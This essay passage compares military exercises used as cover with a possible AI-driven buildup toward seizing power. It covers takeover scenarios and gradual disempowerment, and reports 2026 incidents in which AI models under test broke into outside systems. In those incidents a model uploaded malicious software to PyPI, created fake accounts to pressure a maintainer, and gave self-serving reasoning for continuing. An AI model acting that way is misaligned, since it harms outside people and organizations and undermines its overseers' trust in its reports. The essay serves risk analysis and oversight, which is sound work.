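R. V. Jones, the physicist who headed scientific intelligence at the British Air Ministry during the Second World War, argued that a fake is harder to sustain when observers can check it through several independent channels, because a mismatch in any one can expose it. A canvas tank may fool a camera, but it also needs a warm engine to fool a heat sensor and a crew who talk like a tank crew to fool someone listening to the radio. The CIA's 1980 paper on deception maxims adopted Jones's point but added that a deceiver who controls several channels can make a false story more convincing, because each seems to confirm the others.

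This problem affects cover less than camouflage because the tanks in an exercise are real, and so are their engines, crews and radio messages. Extra channels help only if they pick up something that differs between an exercise and an attack, such as the contents of the medical stores or what diplomats are telling their families.

The channels also have to be independent. In *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo calls it a constant hazard that apparently separate sources have the same origin. Suppose three sources report that troops have received live ammunition, and that such a report is six times as likely before an attack as during an exercise. Three independent reports would raise a 3.3 per cent estimated probability of attack to 88 per cent, but if all three sources had heard the same rumour, the probability would rise only to 17 per cent.

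Automated change-detection programs can now do much of the routine comparing. They mark the differences between a new image of a place and either an older image or a model of how the place normally looks. The results depend on what users have defined as normal. In July 2021, a month-by-month comparison of images of Pogonovo would have shown little change, but a comparison with February would have revealed the equipment that Russia's 41st Army had left there.

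Comparing each September with the one before avoids false alarms about an annual exercise, but it also misses an invasion force the same size as the exercise. A program trained on old images that analysts labelled as harmless exercises will reproduce their habit of assuming that such activity is harmless. One precaution is to compare current activity with several baselines: the previous month, the same month a year earlier, and a fixed date before relations worsened.

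Written baselines can be just as poor. An army's *order of battle* is the list of its units, with their strengths and locations. Grabo writes in her 2002 book that the version intelligence services officially accepted was almost always out of date, because analysts wanted firm proof before they changed an entry. Delays of two or three years were not unusual. The errors did little harm in peacetime, so few non-specialists knew about them. But analysts usually kept the same standard of proof in a crisis, even when large troop movements were plainly under way.

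### The opposite error: Able Archer, 1983

A government can also mistake an exercise for preparations to attack. The best-known possible case is Able Archer 83, a NATO command-post exercise from 7 to 11 November 1983, in which headquarters staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Relations between the Soviet Union and the West were already very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, the United States was about to station new nuclear missiles in West Germany, and the KGB had spent more than two years looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack.

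Declassified American documents describe an unusual Soviet response. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and crews reportedly loaded nuclear bombs onto some fighter-bombers in East Germany. The Soviet air force stopped most routine flying for several days, probably to have more aircraft ready, and flew many reconnaissance missions. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, learned of some of this activity and advised his commander not to raise the American alert level.

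People still disagree about how dangerous the Able Archer exercise was. In May 1984, a US intelligence estimate judged that Soviet leaders did not believe war was imminent. A presidential advisory board re-examined the evidence in 1990, criticized that judgment as too confident, and concluded that the United States might have unknowingly put its relations with Moscow on a hair trigger. In 2020, the historian Simon Miles used records from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that Soviet intelligence knew Able Archer was an exercise and that the war scare is largely a myth.

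The evidence for the Soviet alert during Able Archer is much stronger than the evidence for panic in Moscow. Commanders may put aircraft on alert because they expect an attack, or only because an exercise would be good cover for one and the precaution takes fairly little effort. Nobody has produced a record of Soviet leaders discussing Able Archer as a probable attack. But the danger also depended on NATO's response. If American commanders had matched the Soviet alert, Soviet officers would have seen real nuclear preparations alongside the simulated ones and found it much harder to remain calm.

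Soviet planners had reason to worry about a NATO exercise that turned nuclear. *Cognitive Hyper-Dissonance* (Blackwell, 2020) reviewed more than 200 land-based nuclear exercises that the two sides held between 1950 and 1990. In nearly all the Soviet exercises, the scenario was that NATO was about to use nuclear weapons, and Soviet forces struck first, as soon as their intelligence concluded that NATO's decision was imminent. Blackwell found that each side watched the other's exercises and misread the other's capabilities and intentions.

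Signs that take great effort to produce are less useful for detecting a coming nuclear attack than a land invasion. Grabo notes that a state with long-range nuclear weapons could in theory strike after almost no visible preparation, although few analysts expected it to do so without a crisis beforehand. The remaining signs, such as coded messages, alert levels and moves to wartime headquarters, mostly take little effort to produce, and a realistic nuclear exercise imitates them.

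### Rules for declaring exercises

Governments can make an exercise easier to recognize by agreeing to announce it. An honest government loses little by publishing the dates, place and size of its training, but one that wants to use an exercise as cover must either commit to dates weeks ahead and admit foreign officers or break the rules. A breach can then become an indicator, though only if honest governments usually comply.

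The first notification rules in Europe were part of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political agreement among 35 European and North American states. Governments promised 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops. Inviting observers and announcing large troop movements outside exercises were voluntary, and there were no inspections. The Soviet Union had to report only exercises within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers.

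A second conference opened in Stockholm in January 1984, two months after Able Archer, though governments had agreed before the exercise to hold it. CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) set much stricter rules, doubling the notice period, roughly halving the threshold, and covering troops gathering in one area as well as exercises. Each notification had to give the purpose of the activity, the troops and tanks involved, and the start and end dates of every phase, including the withdrawal. Governments also had to publish a calendar of the following year's activities by 15 November. They could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless it was in the calendar, or one of more than 75,000 unless they had announced it a year before that calendar was due.

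Stockholm also introduced inspections. A government that doubted another's compliance could name an area and ask to send up to four inspectors. The other government had to reply within 24 hours and let the inspectors into the country within 36. They then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both. The host could not refuse on the grounds that it disputed the reasons for the request, but it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year and could keep inspectors out of sensitive sites.

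The Vienna Document of 1990 built on these rules. Its current version, from 2011, covers the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna Document, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Size that requires notice | 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 other armoured vehicles or 250 guns |
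| Observers | Voluntary | Required for larger activities | Required at 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 other armoured vehicles or 250 guns |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each country | Up to three a year, plus visits to check reported forces |

None of these thresholds would have applied to Able Archer, which put few troops in the field. The rules were written for large land forces, which need weeks to prepare and are hardest to hide.

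### Ways around the rules

The Stockholm Document exempts drills that surprise the troops themselves from advance notice, and the Vienna Document kept the exemption. A government can wait until such a drill begins to announce it, and has to invite observers only if it lasts more than 72 hours. Armies have a legitimate reason to test whether units can move without warning, but an attacker could use the exemption to assemble a force under the label of a surprise inspection and cross the border on the third day without having broken a notification rule. Russia's surprise inspection of February 2014 was under way when its forces moved into Crimea.

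A government can also divide a large exercise into parts. The rules apply to activities under a single operational command, so 70,000 troops could train in six separate exercises of fewer than 13,000 each without observers having to be present. *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe*, Ian Davis's review for the Swedish research institute SIPRI, reports that NATO members accused Russia of doing this for years by mixing regular and surprise exercises. Russia also complained about NATO exercises near its borders.

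An exercise can serve as cover for an attack even when its declared times and places are accurate, as Niemen did in 1968. Observers can confirm that the units are where they were declared to be, but not whether they will later be ordered to attack.

### How Ukraine and the Baltic states used the rules

Chapter III of the Vienna Document lets one government ask another to explain "unusual and unscheduled" military activity, as Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE* describes. The other government has 48 hours to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the government that asked can call a meeting of the states concerned, and then a meeting of all participating states.

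Ukraine used the procedure in April 2021, during the first Russian buildup. Russia reportedly didn't attend the joint meeting, but in May it let Swiss inspectors into the Voronezh and Belgorod regions. Only OSCE governments have access to the inspectors' report. The 41st Army had left equipment at Pogonovo, in the Voronezh region, so the inspectors may have passed close to it.

In January 2022 Latvia asked to inspect parts of the Bryansk and Smolensk regions, and Russia refused, citing COVID-19. By then much of the 41st Army was at Yelnya, in Smolensk region.

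On 9 February Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus about Allied Resolve, its upcoming exercise with Russia. According to the Belarusian news service Pozirk (2022), they asked how many soldiers were taking part, with what equipment, and when they would go home. Belarus answered that the exercise was below the reporting threshold. It attended a meeting on 14 February, but the Belarusian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022) said that its attendance did not mean it accepted the use of Chapter III. On the same day Belarus and Ukraine agreed to let each other's officers visit their exercises. Russian troops invaded Ukraine from Belarus on 24 February.

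On 11 February Ukraine sent Russia its own request, asking for the purpose, location and end date of the activity near Ukraine's borders, and for the units and equipment involved. The deadline passed without an answer. On 14 February Russia replied formally that it was conducting no significant activity that required notice and would not attend any meetings, according to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*. It stayed away from a mid-month consultation that 44 states attended, and from a joint session of all the participating states on 18 February.

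In its statement to that session, included in the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), Ukraine put Russian strength near Ukraine and in Crimea at between 126,500 and 150,000 troops, with more than 1,800 tanks. The lower figure is fourteen times the notification threshold. Russia was also saying publicly that some units had finished their exercises and were going home. It could reconcile that claim with its formal reply only by treating the whole force as a collection of small, unrelated exercises.

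Russia's absence from the meetings was weak evidence of an attack, because it had also stayed away in April 2021, when no attack followed. Its refusal of an inspection was somewhat better evidence, since it had accepted one in May, but the pandemic was a plausible excuse that winter. The field hospitals were better evidence than anything Russia did in Vienna.

Davis concludes that the Vienna Document helped draw attention to the buildup but could not reverse it or prevent the invasion. That may overstate how much attention it drew, because Washington had already been publishing its own warnings for weeks. Although the procedure did not slow the buildup, it required Russia to put its explanation in writing, which made the explanation harder to believe and may have helped governments agree on who was responsible.

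### The rules since the invasion

The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) states that Russia suspended its participation in the Vienna Document in January 2022 and abandoned it permanently that March. Russia also rejected a 2019 proposal by Germany and 33 other states for what would have been the first update since 2011, so the 2011 version remains in force.

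Most other states still use the system. *The OSCE as a Yardstick for Multilateral Security* (Douglas, 2025) found that inspections and other visits still took place somewhere in the region every week. However, Ukraine had stopped reporting, and several governments on NATO's eastern border no longer shared sensitive details with every participant. Many experienced inspectors were leaving, and their replacements had never seen the system work normally. In November 2026 the participating states agreed on a budget for 2027 (OSCE, 2026). This required Russia's consent, so the organization can still make some decisions, but the agreement doesn't restore inspections in Russia.

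The rules now work best between countries that are unlikely to attack each other, which limits their value as warning but doesn't remove it. If a government that has complied for years suddenly turns inspectors away, its neighbours will notice. Russia's refusals are now routine, so another one gives no such warning. Graef (2025) argues that in a confrontation, openness about military activity should mainly build confidence in peaceful intentions and in what each side's forces can do. He also wants OSCE states to prepare to monitor a future ceasefire. Inspectors would then check whether forces had pulled back from a line, which is much easier than judging whether an exercise is genuine.

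### Defences that don't depend on guessing

A defender can also take measures that work whatever the neighbour intends. One is a partial alert, which can be worthwhile at a much lower chance of attack than full mobilization. The most useful steps are those that would otherwise delay the rest of the mobilization. If reservists can report within a day but the army needs two days to find trucks for them, requisitioning the trucks early saves a day.

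Able Archer is a reason to choose these steps carefully. Dispersing aircraft makes them harder to destroy without making them much more likely to attack. Loading them with nuclear bombs also prepares them to strike, and the other side can't tell from outside whether the crews intend to do so.

Another approach is to build forces that can survive a first strike. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours. Egypt then built concrete shelters to protect its aircraft whether or not anyone foresaw the next raid. Missile submarines similarly help a nuclear power's weapons survive an attack, and a government that expects its weapons to survive has less reason to launch them on a doubtful warning. However, the defender has to pay for these protections even in years when nobody holds exercises. Aircraft shelters also don't protect a village two kilometres from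 the border, which needs guards who can reach their weapons within minutes.

A third approach is to respond to every large exercise in the same way. The defender might send a brigade to the border each time, or hold its own exercise for as long as the neighbour's lasts. Nobody then has to persuade a minister that this year's exercise is different, or loses credibility when it ends without an attack. In the earlier example, taking partial measures for twenty exercises would cost 4 units, compared with the 10 they would save in a single attack.

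But the neighbour will learn what the response is and can plan around it. It can also hold more exercises to wear the defender out, or keep each one just below the size that triggers a response. If both sides adopt such a rule, each exercise may set off another. Garrett and colleagues include this reciprocity among the risks of military exercises. One of their examples is Immediate Response 2008, an American exercise in Georgia held at the same time as Russia's Kavkaz-2008.

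A response tied to the total force within reach of the border would be harder to evade than one tied to declared exercises, because the total would be the same whether the neighbour declared one exercise, several or none. The defender would still need to set the threshold in advance and resist raising it each time the neighbour left a few more tanks behind.

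## Whether an AI-driven buildup could exploit the same tolerance

Counting the tanks within reach of a border can help warn of an attack because tanks have few peaceful uses, whereas data centres, power stations and robots have many, and companies are adding them quickly for commercial reasons. In an *AI-driven buildup*, advanced AI systems, or people relying on them, would steer the growth of this physical capacity, and eventually of weapons, toward seizing power. Nobody has produced evidence that one is under way. If one began, governments might tolerate it much as they have tolerated familiar exercises.

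The argument that they would has four premises:

- *Capacity*: a hostile buildup needs computing, power, robots, factories or weapons.
- *Resemblance*: each step looks like growth that is already under way.
- *Recent past*: observers compare each step with the last year or two.
- *Speed*: turning capacity into an attack takes less time than responding to it.

If all four premises hold, no single step looks alarming and the attack begins before anyone can stop it. But the argument depends on all four, so someone who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the whole argument a 24 per cent chance.

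### What a seizure of power would need

AI systems run on chips that depend on human workers for electricity, cooling and repairs. A system that turned against people would have to replace those workers with robots or find a way to keep them working. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, describes a buildup of such robots. In the worse of its two endings, the American government lets its AI system fill special economic zones with factories and robots, partly for fear of falling behind China. The robot economy grows until it can do without people, and in 2030 the AI kills most of them with biological weapons.

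In that story the factories matter more after the attack than during it, because making a biological weapon requires a laboratory, not an industrial base. People who already run a government may not need to build anything. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a small group seize power without the many soldiers and officials whose cooperation it would need today. Industrial capacity is therefore more clearly needed to keep power than to take it.

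Rejecting this premise weakens the argument about tolerance without making anyone safer. A plot that needs no buildup gives defenders no buildup to notice.

### Growth that already looks like a buildup

An observer would have to distinguish a hostile buildup from very fast ordinary growth. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of world consumption, and projected growth of roughly 15 per cent a year, to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect about $500 billion of combined capital spending that year, much of it on data centres. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, about twice as many as ten years earlier, and some 4.7 million in use.

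When data centres are being built routinely, one more is almost no evidence of hostile plans, just as a military train is almost no evidence in a month when the army always holds an exercise. The data centre's purpose may be even harder to judge from outside than the train's, because the same chips can be used for a company's accounts or for planning a war. An inspector could confirm a site's owner, size and power supply without learning what its computers will be used for next year.

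The resemblance weakens as a buildup gets closer to being usable in an attack. Most industrial robots are arms bolted to a factory floor and can't threaten anyone outside the building. At some point a hostile system would probably need weapons, which governments watch more closely than warehouses. The main exception is a government that is automating its own armed forces. In *AI 2027*, part of the buildup is military and happens openly because each country fears the other's buildup. National defence then serves as cover for the military buildup, as commerce does for a data centre.

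A large data centre also involves lenders, planning authorities, grid operators and a small number of chip suppliers, any of whom could notice something odd. But these independent sources share a weakness, because they mostly record how big a site is rather than what it is for. The attacks of 1973 and 2023 involved large numbers of participants, who didn't give them away because few knew the plan. Automation would also gradually remove the witnesses, since a factory without workers could start making something else with nobody there to notice.

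### Comparing each year with the last

At 15 per cent growth a year, the electricity used by data centres doubles in about five years, but someone who compared each year only with the one before would see little change and no reason for alarm. This mistake is easy to avoid for buildings and electricity, because companies and governments publish dated figures and satellite operators keep old images.

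AI abilities are harder to measure against a fixed point. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the safety assessment by the maker of the Claude models, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated AI research as "low", but with less conviction than before. Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models had reached the top of the range and further progress would not show up in the scores.

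Developers also revise their standards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated versions of two thresholds, one for automated research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Such revisions may well be improvements, but outsiders can tell whether standards have slipped only if somebody also keeps checking new models against the old versions.

People can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold even when the threshold is fixed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, drew on a private version of the risk report it was reviewing and other unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

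The premise that an AI-driven buildup could exploit the same tolerance is weak for physical growth, which anyone can compare with a fixed baseline, and stronger for the abilities that would make the physical capacity dangerous.

### How fast capacity could become an attack

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a report by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, warns that AI systems act faster than people can respond. In the worst cases, people might have too little time to contain a problem after detecting it.

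In July 2026, two OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), they took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. Discovery can take months, as when Anthropic learned only in August that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January. But Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion, relying substantially on its own AI defences, so speed can help defenders too.

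Physical force takes longer to assemble. American car makers stopped building civilian cars in February 1942, but Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, begun in the spring of 1941, didn't reach one aircraft an hour until 1944. Factories full of adaptable robots might switch to military production much faster, but they would still need explosives and fuel.

The premises about resemblance and speed are therefore hard to satisfy together. Egypt could attack straight from an exercise because the exercise had put real guns and bridges beside the canal. A buildup that looks more innocent, such as a data centre, needs more work before anyone can use it as a weapon, and that work takes time and is easier to recognize. Both premises can be true if the equipment suits civilian and military use equally well, or if governments have already put large numbers of real weapons under AI control. The second possibility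 seems more worrying to me than a secret robot army.

 

An arsenal that a government had built openly for its own defence would already be in position, as the armies around Czechoslovakia were in August 1968.

How much warning a government needs also depends on how well it has prepared. In spring 2025, IST ran two exercises simulating a crisis at an AI company and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue for comprehensive emergency plans. If officials had already agreed who may order a data centre to shut down, and on what evidence, they could act even if the warning came later.

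### Exercises end, but industrial growth doesn't

When an exercise ends and the troops go home, the defender has one more case in which the activity proved harmless. Industrial growth produces no such false alarms or returns to normal, because data centres stay open and capacity keeps rising. It therefore fits the moving baseline better than the pattern of Egypt's autumn manoeuvres. The closest military parallel is the equipment that Russia's 41st Army left at Pogonovo in 2021. Even capacity built for an innocent reason shortens the time anyone would need to misuse it.

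Data centre construction also has no end date, so defenders cannot use an overrun as a warning sign. The same was true of China's unannounced naval deployment of November 2026.

Growth can still condition observers, because each year the world has more computing power and no attack follows. But the quiet years are evidence against a plot only if a plotter might have struck during them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer sees a 5 per cent chance that some system or group is preparing to seize power. If a plotter had a 20 per cent chance of striking in any given year, ten quiet years should lower the estimate to about 0.6 per cent. The estimate should stay at 5 per cent if a plotter would wait until it was strong enough and could not have reached that point yet.

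Israel gained nothing from Egypt's exercises, and it had an intelligence service whose job was to watch the Egyptian army. In an AI-driven buildup, by contrast, the companies and governments best placed to notice warning signs would also be profiting from the growth, and they might not have identified any opponent to watch. They could explain away a warning sign because taking it seriously would threaten their profits, even if they had never become used to such signs.

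### Who makes the habituation argument

*The Lemoine Effect*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), comes close to making this argument. The title refers to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed after claiming that one of the company's AI systems was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person always raises a concern about AI too early, that other people correctly dismiss it, and that society keeps dismissing it after the technology has improved. In a companion essay, *Will there be warning shots?*, they predict that when AI systems make more competent attempts to escape human control, the news will be "an old story".

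The essays describe two processes. In one, a false alarm discredits every later warning of the same kind, much as Israelis who expected war in May 1973 lost credibility when none came. In the other, the baseline moves as companies and governments accept slightly worse behaviour each time. Both processes concern what AI systems do rather than what anyone builds. Neither essay argues that people will miss a hostile buildup because they are used to seeing ordinary data centres go up, so that claim rests on an analogy with the military cases. *AI 2027* doesn't support it either, since the officials in its story approve the robot factories out of fear and ambition rather than habit.

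### AI models in real systems, 2026

The 2026 incidents are a chance to see whether people are growing used to warning signs from AI. In each, a model that was supposed to be taking part in a cybersecurity exercise acted against real people or companies.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic later found a fourth case. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

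In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. In July Anthropic took this to be what the model believed and called the incidents closer to operational failures. But the model had considerable evidence that the systems were real, and when researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger evidence, it usually carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. By September Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards excuses for continuing, and that the company had been wrong to infer the model's beliefs from what it wrote. Some American analysts made a similar mistake in 1968, when they described Soviet exercises in the words of the Soviet press. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task.

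The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, says staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 test runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

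*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then recreated the situation in simulation. The model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Tests of models from other companies gave similar results.

Test conditions partly explain each of these incidents, because the testers had switched off safeguards that normally accompany the models. But the same explanation will be available for every future incident in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A run of harmless tests is also weak evidence about the next model. According to IST, earlier OpenAI models had given up when they met the same obstacle as the models that reached Hugging Face.

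### Whether the warnings are losing their effect

In August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares described the response to earlier warning signs as more or less "a collective shrug". A year later the response was much stronger. IST lists appeals to the White House and Congress for a federal investigation, a House subcommittee's request for a briefing, and an order from state attorneys general that OpenAI preserve its records. On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), the president of METR remarked on the recent rise in interest and concern.

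That September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and his warning spread. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that other people had said much the same before to far less effect. If people simply got used to repeated warnings, Coxon's should have drawn less attention than the earlier ones. The summer's incidents may have made him easier to believe, though one resignation isn't enough to show that.

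Concern doesn't ensure action, as Israel's specialists found in October 1973, but the organizations involved did change their practices. AISI no longer leaves internet access on as standard, and Anthropic added monitoring and agreed to an outside investigation by METR. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. Whether 30 per cent seems good depends on the baseline, since it is a great improvement on Mythos 5 but very bad by the ordinary standard that a tool shouldn't attack strangers. Anthropic called the rates concerning, so it had not simply come to accept such behaviour as normal.

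Official assurances deserve the same scrutiny. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". Its case rests partly on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it lists as a limitation that it may have underestimated those capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

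Anyone reassured by the limited abilities of today's models has to check those abilities again with each new model, because models improve. Israel was calm about Egypt in 1973 and Hamas in 2023 largely because it thought neither could do much, and it didn't revise that opinion as they trained.

### A scale on which repetition counts

An observer who is used to incidents reacts less to the tenth than to the first. IST has proposed a warning scale for AI, adapted from the indicators of Cold War warning intelligence, in which repeated incidents raise the warning level. Its seven signs include deception, manipulation, resisting shutdown, and acquiring resources without permission.

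| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | None of the signs |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3, high | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more signs together, or signs growing more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, concealment, measurable harm |
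| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, correction doesn't work and the harm is large |

An incident that would be Level 2 on its own helps to establish Level 3 if it recurs. IST's *Q&A* (2026) with the scale's designers explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. It also says that developers often dismiss early signs in real products as "glitches", and that a written scale makes this harder.

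IST rated the summer's incidents at Level 2 because they had reached live systems and shared one sign, the unauthorized acquisition of resources. Fixed criteria help, but applying them still takes judgment, and this rating is open to question. IST itself reported that the British incident combined three signs, and even two together fall under Level 3. Someone else might argue for Level 1, since everything happened during tests. The published criteria also set no period over which to count incidents, so an analyst who restarted the count every year would again be using a moving baseline.

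The scale would also miss most of an AI-driven buildup because it tracks how models behave. Its only sign that concerns physical capacity is acquiring resources without permission, so factories and power stations that a government had approved wouldn't count at any level.

### Losing control without an enemy

People could also lose control without anyone intending to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that economies and governments need people. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. Companies have to offer what people want to buy, and states depend on taxing people's earnings. If AI systems did most of the work better and more cheaply, companies and states would need people less and would lose much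 of their reason to serve human interests.

Each step would make sense to whoever took it. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that didn't. Companies that automated would spend their profits on political influence, which would make further automation easier. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people stay rich but have less and less say, from a severe one, in which they can no longer afford land and energy. In the mild case, rapid growth might hide the change.

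This account still involves physical growth, but it doesn't require cover or an attack. It doesn't require habituation either, because people might see what was happening and still fail to agree on how to stop it. An intelligence service that searched thoroughly for hostile intent could miss the problem even if it correctly reported that there was none.

There are reasons to doubt this argument. Workers' share of income has survived a century of automation, and voters could tax AI profits and share them out while they still had the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines replaced particular tasks, whereas AI may compete at nearly all mental work, and that a state funded by AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Statisticians can test both views. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers' shares of income and tax revenue should both fall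 well below their 2025 levels. Comparing each year with 2025 would reveal the decline sooner than comparing it with the year before.

A gradual loss of influence could also make a sudden one easier. By the time a hostile system or group appeared, people might already have handed over the factories, power supplies and weapons it needed, each for a good commercial or military reason. It would then not need a buildup of its own.
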